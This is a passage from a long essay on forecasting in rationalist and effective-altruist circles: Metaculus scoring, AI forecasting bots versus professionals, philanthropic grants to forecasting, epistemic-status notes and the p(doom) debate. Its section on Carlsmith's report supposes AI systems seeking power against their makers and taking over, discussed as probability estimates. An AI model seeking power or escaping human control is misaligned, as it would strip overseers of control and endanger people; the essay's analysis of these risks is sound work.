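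The community did better on 88 AI questions with numerical answers. The staff scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a probability curve as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("Will the answer be below 10? Below 11?") and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096. Spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172, and the staff calculated that the probability of a gap that large arising by luck was less than one in a thousand. But an even spread is again an easy baseline to beat, because few people who know anything about a subject think the extreme values are as likely as the middle.

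On these numerical questions, the weighted formula did slightly worse than the plain community prediction, at 0.103. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the three staff, explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and that pushing forecasts further towards the extremes made this worse. That technique, GJP's most successful, helps only when the crowd is too cautious.

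The analysis contains a more basic caveat. Its AI questions included export bans, company funding and the popularity of research fields, and a good record on those doesn't guarantee a good forecast of AGI. Metaculus was also less than eight years old at the time, so it could not have scored any forecasts made ten years ahead.

An average score can also hide errors that all go in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had written in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own forecasts had also underestimated progress. His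 comparison did not score Metaculus, where forecasters spent much of 2025 pushing back their predicted dates for general AI, just as AI was beginning to exceed most people's expectations.

### Who uses the forecasts

The site's best-documented users care about events within a year or so. According to Metaculus, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included combined probability estimates for the first time in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. Eight of the site's professional forecasters gave the agency regular forecasts and written analysis. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates has used contests on the site to find talent, and several top performers received job offers. More than 17,000 people signed up for its second contest. A journalist at the Spanish newspaper *El País* worked with Metaculus on forecasts for the many elections of 2024. Bright Line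 Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, wanted to compare Metaculus users' forecasts with the views of 500 academics.

Metaculus also lists writers and public figures who have cited it, including Yglesias, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Vox and *Fast Company* have covered its forecasts.

People use the AGI medians mostly as a summary of opinion. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on the future of AI, cites the general-AI question in its articles on self-improving AI and on the drawbacks of accelerating AI, and calls it useful for seeing "how informed forecasters assess AGI timelines". This is a reasonable use of the median. The Decoder also described it as a community forecast, but added that Metaculus scores its users for accuracy. A reader could easily conclude that the site had tested its users on questions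 like this one.

### Bots against people

Since 2024 Metaculus has also been testing whether AI can forecast as well as its users. Developers enter bots that look up news and then have a language model estimate a probability. They compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026).

To compare bots with people, Metaculus picks ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site, much as GJP picked its superforecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other 198, so that a bot could not make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts and used the formula above to compare them. The professionals had three days per question and could read each other's comments, while the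 bots had ninety minutes and could not see the professionals' answers.

The newest results are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. A score below zero means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
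| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | not given (p = 0.94) |

In the spring of 2025, the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, the difference was 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual forecasters are still human, but only four professionals beat every bot that summer, down from nine of the ten in spring 2025.

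The bots improved partly because the language models got better and partly because developers learned to use them. In a May review of its earlier tournaments, Metaculus (2026) found that the best bots had gained 5 to 11 points per question from the software that guides the model through searching, forecasting and checking. That gain equaled about nine months of progress in the models themselves. Adding more bots did not bring a similar gain. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals because the weak bots pulled the median away from the right answer.

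The May review found that the models were close to the community prediction in accuracy, ahead of the public and behind the professionals. It also includes results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest that anyone can enter. In spring 2026, a simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd out of 1,130, but also only 33rd among the 54 that answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Specialised bots did much better. One built by the company Preseen came third, and on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who reported this and works with Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches because the entrants don't all face the same conditions.

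These results became part of a debate that ran through the second half of 2026. In July, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had reached the level of the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute largely agreed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on its own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, citing Metaculus's finding that its professionals had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly comparison. That was accurate for the 2024 and 2025 tournaments, but the large margin disappeared in the next set of results, published in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

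The best bots and the best human forecasters are about equally accurate on short-range questions, but both seem to underestimate AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields have underestimated its progress every year. By November 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given a 5% chance of this happening before the end of the year.

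## Philanthropic money for forecasting, 2016–2026

A yearly contest like Alexander's can run on a blog and volunteers, but a website with professional staff or a research institute costs millions. Within effective altruism, most of the traceable money for forecasting came through Open Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on grants. Its largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a name it said better suited its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

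### Half a million dollars for Tetlock

In December 2015 Tetlock posted on Twitter to gauge interest in an "Alpha Pundit Challenge". He wanted to convert prominent commentators' vague predictions into numbers that could be scored. Several people at Open Philanthropy already followed his research, so the organisation asked about his funding. In March 2016 it recommended a $500,000 grant that he could spend on any of his forecasting work. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* explains the decision in detail.

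Tetlock also had in mind "adversarial collaboration tournaments", in which experts on both sides of a polarised argument, such as the one over Barack Obama's health care law, would write forecasting questions about it and then answer them. Neither project was about AI. He hoped both would calm political debate, since a commentator who states probabilities leaves a record that others can check and has a reason to listen to opponents who might improve her forecasts.

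Open Philanthropy justified the grant using the same criteria it used to compare causes. Better forecasting could affect many important decisions, Tetlock seemed able to use more money than he had, and his earlier work had produced real insights and some public attention. Open Philanthropy also had plenty of doubts. Tetlock expected to have little time for the projects, and nobody involved seemed to have much experience running a large public project. He had already raised $200,000 elsewhere, so the grant might replace money that other donors would have given. Open Philanthropy called the grant speculative and, for the time being, a one-off.

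The write-up also repeated a news article's claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, which Arb later questioned. The decision probably did not depend on that claim, because Open Philanthropy was mainly backing a researcher with a long record. The evidence that individual forecasting skill lasts has held up much better than that claim.

Open Philanthropy gave Nate Silver's influence on how people analyse American elections as an example of moderate longer-term success. It would have been delighted if people routinely compared policy claims with the best available forecasts, but thought the grant very unlikely to bring that about directly. It also forecast a 50% chance that by the end of 2016 the Alpha Pundit Challenge, or something like it, would have converted at least five more vague predictions into numbers. A single 50% forecast is little evidence of its staff's accuracy,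 but Open Philanthropy was at least trying the practice it was funding.

### Websites and an institute, 2021–2023

By 2021 Open Philanthropy was paying for forecasts about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* records a $121,124 contract with the forecasting company Hypermind to work with Metaculus on a tournament about computer hardware, benchmarks, research trends and AI's economic impact.

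Much more went to forecasting websites. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for US security agencies, received $7,993,780 for forecasting platforms in September 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"*. Metaculus received a grant in May 2022 and a second, of $3 million, in April 2023. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* justifies the second grant by arguing that a better website would produce more accurate and better calibrated forecasts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and that organisations working on those subjects would then make better decisions. GJP had provided evidence for the claim about forecasts, at least on short-range questions, but not for the claim about decisions.

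Open Philanthropy's hopes for Tetlock's work had also changed since 2016, when it wanted the work to lead to more civil arguments about things like health care. In October 2021 it gave the University of Pennsylvania $275,000 so that his team could plan a forecasting tournament. In December 2022 it gave $6,305,675 over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded and where he is chief scientist. The money was for a new forecasting platform and tests of different techniques. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* describes forecasting as a tool "to improve public policy and reduce existential risk".

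Another large donor, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund was particularly interested in forecasts for ten or more years ahead, far beyond the range GJP had tested. It also wanted excellent forecasters to be able to make a career of forecasting, and suggested founding an institute for them.

To spend its money faster, the Future Fund gave trusted people budgets for recommending grants. According to a guess in Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Future Fund*, one of them was probably behind the $2 million that set up the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting in London, which publishes experienced forecasters' predictions and reasons. EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* also gives a figure of $2 million, as of July 2022. But in 2026 someone from the centre wrote that it had not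 received millions and had earned most of its money from clients. FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 may have kept the centre from receiving or keeping the full amount, but that is only a guess.

Manifold, the play-money prediction market, also applied to the Future Fund. US regulators had shut down earlier attempts at real-money markets, so Manifold Markets' *Predicting for Good* proposes letting people bet real money as long as their withdrawals go to charity. Effective altruists have put millions into Manifold through grants and investments, according to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post by a trader once ranked first on the site. The investments make the philanthropic total harder to calculate, because investors hope to get their money back.

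### A programme for decision-makers, 2024–2025

Until 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI governance team handled its forecasting grants. That August, it hired the economist Benjamin Tereick to lead the work. He came from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where, according to Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick*, he had studied how to reward and combine forecasts about the long term and catastrophes. By January 2024, he had one full-time colleague, Javier Prieto, and in February they announced that forecasting was now an official focus area.

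The new programme's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) was excited about projects that would persuade decision-makers to use forecasting more, and projects that would give them accurate forecasts on questions that might affect their choices. He wanted to fund such work in global health as well as on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had by then been funding forecasting for eight years, but Tereick wrote that the team did not yet know which type of project was most promising. It planned to keep looking for the most plausible account of how forecasting leads to better outcomes.

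Its reasons for supporting Metaculus changed only slightly. When it gave the site another $2.75 million in April 2024, it repeated the argument about accurate forecasts and better decisions almost word for word. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* adds that Metaculus had a strong track record and sold forecasting services directly to organisations, including tournaments on subjects of their choice. Clients who pay for forecasts want answers to their questions, which can't be assumed for questions that volunteers post online.

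In May 2024 the programme gave $550,000 to Sage, a small software group. Open Philanthropy's *Sage — Software Tools for Forecasting* names two of its products: Fatebook, which lets people record and score their own predictions much as PredictionBook did, and Quantified Intuitions, which offers calibration practice. The most direct attempt to reach decision-makers was a $200,000 grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Swift Centre — Forecasting Workshops*, for workshops with British policymakers and a public report on what the workshops covered.

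The largest award came in February 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute received $10,080,000 over three years. The grant funded work on making forecasts more relevant to policy, estimates of existential risks, a search for early warning signs of them, and basic research into what Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* calls the "methodological challenges of existential risk forecasts". Open Philanthropy was therefore treating extinction forecasting as an unsolved research problem, and the institute would be producing estimates while it was still working out how far to trust them.

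### Forecasting as a job

In 2016 Tetlock talked about hiring superforecasters to run his new projects day to day. By 2025 the institute he had co-founded was receiving an average of $3.4 million a year from its main funder, Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive wrote in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that most of the institute's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research. The institute had also done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving.

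Paid work made long projects possible, since a volunteer is unlikely to spend three years finding out how to elicit forecasts from biologists. But many of the people who know most about forecasting now earn their living from it, so a funder who wants a disinterested opinion on whether it is worth the money has fewer people to ask. The 2026 post argued that donors should stop funding the field, and those who replied included the institute's chief executive, a member of the Swift Centre and someone with a pending job application at the institute. Having an interest doesn't make them wrong, and the chief executive and the applicant declared theirs at the start.

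People also moved between forecasting and funding. Tereick researched forecasting before he took charge of the grants. Ajeya Cotra, who made predictions for 2026 that AI surpassed within months, worked at Coefficient Giving until 2025. People with this background can judge technical proposals well, but they may also be more inclined than outsiders to think that forecasting matters.

With so few funders, one organisation's change of mind could affect the whole field.

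### The Forecasting Fund closes

The last big initiative of the programme, by then called Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, focused on AI systems that forecast. Its *Request for Proposals* offered about $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Staff expected AI to match or beat top superforecasters soon, which would make forecasts much cheaper and quicker to obtain. They also wanted tools to break vague questions into ones forecasters can answer and to explain the reasoning behind a forecast, because a good track record alone often doesn't convince decision-makers. A separate strand covered tools for sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers. Staff had considered whether the money might speed up AI development in general, but thought the sums were too small and the projects too specialised for this to outweigh the benefits.

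The call for proposals also explained why an accurate forecast may be useless. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, the news matters to millions of people, but hardly any should act differently. Staff preferred conditional forecasts, such as how far emissions would fall under a carbon tax of a given size. These are harder to score because only one of the possible policies will take effect.

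Proposals were due on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says that "key forecasting grants" continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, but it does not list any on the old fund's page.

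Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure there or in its notice to applicants. It was not short of money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the announcement and the closure, reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, and that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. The letter does not mention the Forecasting Fund.

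In it, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. New models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or subject experts had predicted, and over the previous couple of years the experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters. This may help explain the closure, because a funder who believes it has less reason to pay generalists for their views on AI. But Berger did not connect it with the closure, and the same results could justify spending more on finding out who does forecast AI well. Another possible explanation is that AI was about to make human forecasters unnecessary. That fits the timing, but it doesn't easily explain the decision to also fund fewer projects on forecasting by AI.

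Forecasting proposals now have to compete with other work on AI or catastrophic risks. More money is available in that area, where Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But the competition is also tougher, because a forecasting tournament has to look like a better use of money than another team of safety researchers. Projects with no connection to AI, such as Tetlock's original plan for pundits, have lost their most obvious source of support. The Forecasting Research Institute is safer than most, because its three-year award of February 2025 should last until around the beginning of 2028.

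### Was it $100 million?

According to the 2026 post, total EA spending on forecasting was "near $100M". The table lists the grants made through Open Philanthropy for which the amount and either the date or the purpose are public.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | University of Pennsylvania (Tetlock) | $500,000 | Any forecasting work |
| March 2021 | Hypermind | $121,124 | AI forecasting tournament |
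| August 2021 | University of California, Berkeley | $53,983 | Course development |
| September 2021 | ARLIS | $7,993,780 | Forecasting platforms |
| October 2021 | University of Pennsylvania (Tetlock) | $275,000 | Tournament planning |
| December 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | $6,305,675 | Research and a new platform |
| April 2023 | Metaculus | $3,000,000 | Platform development |
| November 2023 | Forecasting Research Institute | $60,000 | Analysis of historical forecasts |
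| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2,750,000 | Platform development |
| May 2024 | Sage | $550,000 | Software tools |
| December 2024 | Centre for Economic Policy Research | $125,210 | Economic effects of cash transfers |
| February 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | $10,080,000 | General support |
| Date not given | Swift Centre | $200,000 | Workshops for policymakers |
| **Total** | | **$32,014,772** | |

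Tetlock's group at Pennsylvania and the Forecasting Research Institute received 54% of this money, and ARLIS and Metaculus received another 43%. The workshops for policymakers received 0.6%. The institute also spent some of its money on making forecasts useful to governments, so the true share for that purpose is higher than 0.6%, but most of the money went to research and websites.

The total is too low because it leaves out the Metaculus grant of May 2022 and anything Open Philanthropy gave after February 2025. A commenter on the EA Forum put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. The table has only one grant dated 2025, the institute's $10.08 million, so about $5.8 million is unaccounted for. The commenter's figure is plausible, since another grant to Metaculus of the usual size would account for about half the difference. If it is right, Open Philanthropy's total rises to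 about $38 million. Adding the $2 million that the Swift Centre reportedly received from the Future Fund would bring the combined total to about $40 million.

Even on more generous assumptions, the total falls well short of $100 million. By the summer of 2022 the Future Fund had awarded about $8 million under "epistemic institutions", the heading Manifold used for its application. Counting all of that as forecasting, instead of only the Swift Centre's share, brings the total to $46 million. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records $4,132,488 for Epoch AI, partly to help forecast the development of advanced AI, although Open Philanthropy classed it as spending on AI risk. Including it brings the total to $50 million. The missing Metaculus grant, earlier support for Epoch AI and the investments in Manifold would together have to add about $50 million more to reach $100 million.

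The post's author said the totals came from the funder's own spreadsheets, and promised a correction after the Swift Centre objected. The post also seems to overstate Sage's funding, which it puts in the millions, while the table lists a grant of $550,000. About $50 million is a better estimate of what effective altruists have spent on forecasting in the ordinary sense. A higher figure is defensible if it includes the wider research on when advanced AI will arrive.

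## Stated credences, epistemic-status notes and p(doom), 2009–2026

Most of the grants paid for forecasts that somebody would eventually score, but rationalists and effective altruists exchange many more probabilities that nobody scores, in blog posts, reports and conversation. They attach numbers to claims, open posts with a note on how sure they are and why, and ask each other for their p(doom). None of these conventions came from the tournament, although it made the numbers easier to defend.

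### Putting a number on a claim

Rationalists were stating credences well before 2011. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, describes one way to arrive at a credence. The reader imagines a ticket that pays $100 if a claim turns out to be true. The most they would pay for the ticket and the least they would sell it for give a range for their credence. Karnofsky tried this on the claim that fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030. He would never pay $80 for the ticket or sell it for $20, so his credence was somewhere between 20% and 80%, and he took 50% as a starting point.

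The ticket helps because people think differently about spending money than about sounding sensible in conversation. Like Hanson's bets, it doesn't work for extinction.

Karnofsky bases his case for using probabilities mainly on decision theory, and he says his essay overlaps a good deal with the Sequences. He cites calibration training and Alexander's yearly predictions as evidence that intuitive probabilities can be accurate, and refers readers to *Superforecasting* for research on who is good at estimating them. The tournament therefore supports a habit he had other reasons to recommend.

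Some people object that AI risk involves "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can calculate the odds. One LessWrong user replied that Knight himself allowed for "estimates" where there is no sound way to group past cases, and that a figure such as Alexander's 33% for AI catastrophe is one of these. A critic answered that people can make estimates, but that intuition needs feedback to become accurate, which people estimating the risk of extinction never get.

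### Epistemic status

Many posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum open with a line headed "epistemic status", which might say that the author spent five hours on the subject and has no training in it. *Epistemic status*, an EA Forum explainer from 2022, suggests that writers mention their possible biases, their qualifications, the time they spent and who gave them feedback. It also recommends saying which argument convinced them, because an author may fill a post with data but believe the conclusion mostly because of one conversation with a professional.

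Epistemic-status notes go back to a blogger called Muflax, who tagged posts by how strongly he believed them. Gwern Branwen adopted the idea, using a scale of eight terms from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible". Most of these come from a list that US intelligence analysts use in their National Intelligence Estimates. Alexander later turned the tag into free text, mainly to warn readers about his more speculative posts. Branwen had volunteered for GJP, but he credits Muflax with the idea. The only connection between the notes and the tournament seems to be their common background in the intelligence agencies' trouble with vague words.

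Free text also allowed jokes, such as "Epistemic status: Divine revelation", an example in the EA Forum explainer. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed that LessWrong give authors a short menu with options such as "exploratory" and "my best guess". The user quanticle supported a fixed list because he ignored most existing notes, which he thought authors used to show off their wit. Another user objected that every option on a menu would be slightly wrong.

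Raemon had been thinking of a blogger whose post sounded more confident than she was. She had explained that worrying about sounding modest enough made it harder for her to think. With an epistemic-status note at the top of a post, a writer can admit her doubts once and then argue as forcefully as she likes.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein worried that putting "60%" above 5,000 words of aggressive argument might make the author look so rational that readers believe all of it, instead of making them more careful. Neither Klein nor the explainer had data on this, but the explainer supports part of his point. It warns that readers often absorb a conclusion despite the disclaimer, and advises authors to repeat serious doubts in the body of the post.

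Open Philanthropy asked its own researchers to go further. In *Reasoning transparency*, Muehlhauser (2017) advises authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, say which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. The support might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, or an intuition. His model is a review of the Against Malaria Foundation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has 125 endnotes, though he thinks this much work is rarely worthwhile. He cites no research on forecasting tournaments.

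The guidance helps with the old complaint that a guess looks the same as a well-supported number. One of Muehlhauser's examples puts the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at no less than 10% "with moderate robustness" and no less than 1% "with high robustness". In another, he published probabilities that cows and chickens are conscious, but said he had little reason to think his judgments on the subject were well calibrated.

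### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Like Eli Lifland's estimate of 35%, Carlsmith's is the product of six conditional probabilities, and he gives reasons for each one.

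| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
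| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. He based the 65% for the first step on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy. He gave the third step only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems before anyone deployed a system. For the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control. He admitted he hadn't thought very much about the sixth.

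If each of the first five probabilities rises by ten percentage points, the final estimate rises to 12%, and if each falls by ten points, it drops to 1.8%. Someone who now thinks the first step is nearly certain and changes only that probability, to 95%, would get 7.5%. Using low and high estimates for every step, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

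In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the individual steps, but modest increases in the first five, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would be enough to bring the total above 10%.

Lifland, who reviewed the report, used much the same six steps for his own estimate, though for 2100. His figure is almost seven times Carlsmith's original one. More than half of that gap, on a multiplicative scale, comes from the third and fifth steps, to which Lifland gave 75% and 80%. The two men can therefore focus their argument on how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar disaster. Superforecasters later answered Carlsmith's questions and gave much lower numbers.

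Splitting a forecast into a chain of steps can also bias the answer. Carlsmith worried that people find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier steps have come true. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to the higher set of numbers, which yields 12%, and the lower set, which yields 1.8%. Her overall probability should be their average, 6.9%. If she instead uses the midpoint for each step, she gets Carlsmith's 5.1%, which is too low because each step that comes true is evidence for the higher set and should raise her estimates for the steps that follow.

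People may also be reluctant to give any step more than about 90%, in which case every extra step lowers the total. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he was trying to make the versions agree and said he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also recognised that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps failed, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

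Lifland raised a different objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought the report made safety look like the default, when safety might require people to achieve something difficult. Nate Soares of MIRI had a similar concern. If survival requires five things to go right and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 67%. The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but the steps now lead to survival, so reluctance to give any step a probability as high as 95% makes the risk look larger instead of smaller.

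Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and did not think his steps were precise enough to count as forecasts the way prediction-market questions do. He also warned that most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI. He gave the numbers to tell readers what he meant by a significant risk and to make it easier for them to disagree.

A year earlier, in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord had published a better-known estimate of about a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century. He started from expert opinion that AI had roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within that time. Together, these figures imply about a 20% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, but Ord did not break that 20% into steps. His estimate avoids the biases of a long chain of steps, and Carlsmith accepts that a chain is not always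 the better method. But readers who think 20% is too high can't tell which part of Ord's reasoning they disagree with.

### From a jibe to a metric

The term p(doom) seems to have started with Tim Tyler, a programmer who used it in a LessWrong comment in May 2009, two years before the tournament. He used it again in 2010 to make fun of the people who now take it seriously. He wrote that anyone interested in p(DOOM) should probably not consult a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their money, by which he meant MIRI. Other users voted the comment down to minus four.

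The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used the term in late 2021, in one of MIRI's published conversations with other researchers. A LessWrong user who looked for earlier examples found none between Tyler's comments and Shah's. Shah may have heard the term in private conversation or invented it independently.

The term "p(doom)" spread widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public about AI, newspapers started asking well-known people for their estimates, and a *New York Times* headline called p(doom) a "grim new A.I. metric". The Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label after the term in 2024.

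In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14.4%. A journalist reporting the typical researcher's p(doom) could therefore give a figure nearly three times as high by using the mean instead of the median.

### What the number leaves open

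People's published figures often answer different questions:

| Who | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord (2020) | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century |
| Holden Karnofsky (2022) | 10–90% | AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives very soon |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher (2023) | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
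| Paul Christiano (2023) | 22% | AI takeover |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2024) | More than 50% | His own impression |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2024) | 10–20% | His view after allowing for what other people think |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher (2026) | More than 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher (2026) | 50% | Catastrophe, if someone builds superintelligence |

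Christiano's case shows how much p(doom) depends on which outcome counts as doom. Less than a week after he published his figures, a headline in *The Independent* gave his view as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". A reader who took that to mean an AI takeover would have thought his estimate was more than twice as high as it was. *Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, argues that people should give separate probabilities for extinction and for loss of control, since preventing them may take different measures. A commenter pointed out that "we're doomed" can mean either that a disaster will happen or that nobody can prevent it.

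Deadlines make a similar difference. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years and 53% over seventy-five. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King complains that people use the term for periods from five years to two hundred, and that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time in the future. Some people also include nuclear war and climate change in p(doom).

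Many people also don't say whether their p(doom) assumes that AGI arrives. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and would then have a 40% chance of killing everyone, can truthfully give her p(doom) as 20%, or as 40% if she assumes AGI arrives. Her number may also depend on what she assumes governments will do. A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that the risk might be much lower under effective global regulation, and that a single number makes it sound like a constant of nature.

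Neither GJP nor Metaculus would have asked a question as vague as p(doom). If p(doom) had come from the tournament, people would probably have agreed on an outcome and a date before comparing numbers.

### The 2026 dispute

In a 2026 post, a LessWrong user who describes himself as a rationalist with a special interest in AI risk argued against the term p(doom), saying that it is vague, encourages double counting and makes people fatalistic. Yudkowsky, whose own p(doom) is above 95%, had already asked people to stop using the term, as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records.

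To show how vague p(doom) is, the author describes meeting people who expected AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but gave a p(doom) of about zero, because they thought the AI would keep a few thousand people alive to study. He doesn't object to vague language itself, since a listener knows she has learned little from "I'm worried about AI". But if she hears "40%", she may think she has understood exactly what the speaker believes.

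He explains double counting with a jar of beans. The first person writes down a guess of 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees the first guess and compromises on 3,000. The written guesses average 2,000, while their independent guesses would have averaged 3,000. The first person's opinion has three times the weight of the expert's in the written average. The same thing happens if Hinton lowers his estimate because his colleagues are less worried, and the colleagues then count his lower figure as further evidence. Double counting also affects attempts to combine p(doom)s the way GJP combined forecasts, because that method relied on forecasters having separate evidence.

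The post's remedy is to ask what changed a person's mind and by how much. Suppose a pessimist starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, then hears about a promising alignment technique and moves to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, but he has found evidence that favours survival by a factor of 11. A listener who started at 20% and found the evidence equally convincing would fall to about 2%, but she wouldn't learn of it if she asked only for his p(doom).

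This is sound advice for a long conversation, but it is harder to follow with a stranger, because most people can't say how strong their evidence is any more precisely than they can state their p(doom).

The author illustrates the charge of fatalism with a man who tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She wonders whether he is committed and answers 14%, which makes him more doubtful too. The author thinks company and government leaders do something similar when they predict that their rivals will never slow down, because the rivals then conclude that these leaders won't either. A low p(doom) can also mislead. Some people's estimates are low only because they expect humanity to see the danger and stop, but others may take a low estimate as a reason to carry on.

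Several readers replied that almost nobody has that much influence. One estimated that the risk would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst choices, so he could treat p(doom) much as he would the weather. This answers the objection for him, but not for the head of an AI company or a large group deciding together. They would do better to give one figure for a world that slows down and another for a world that doesn't.

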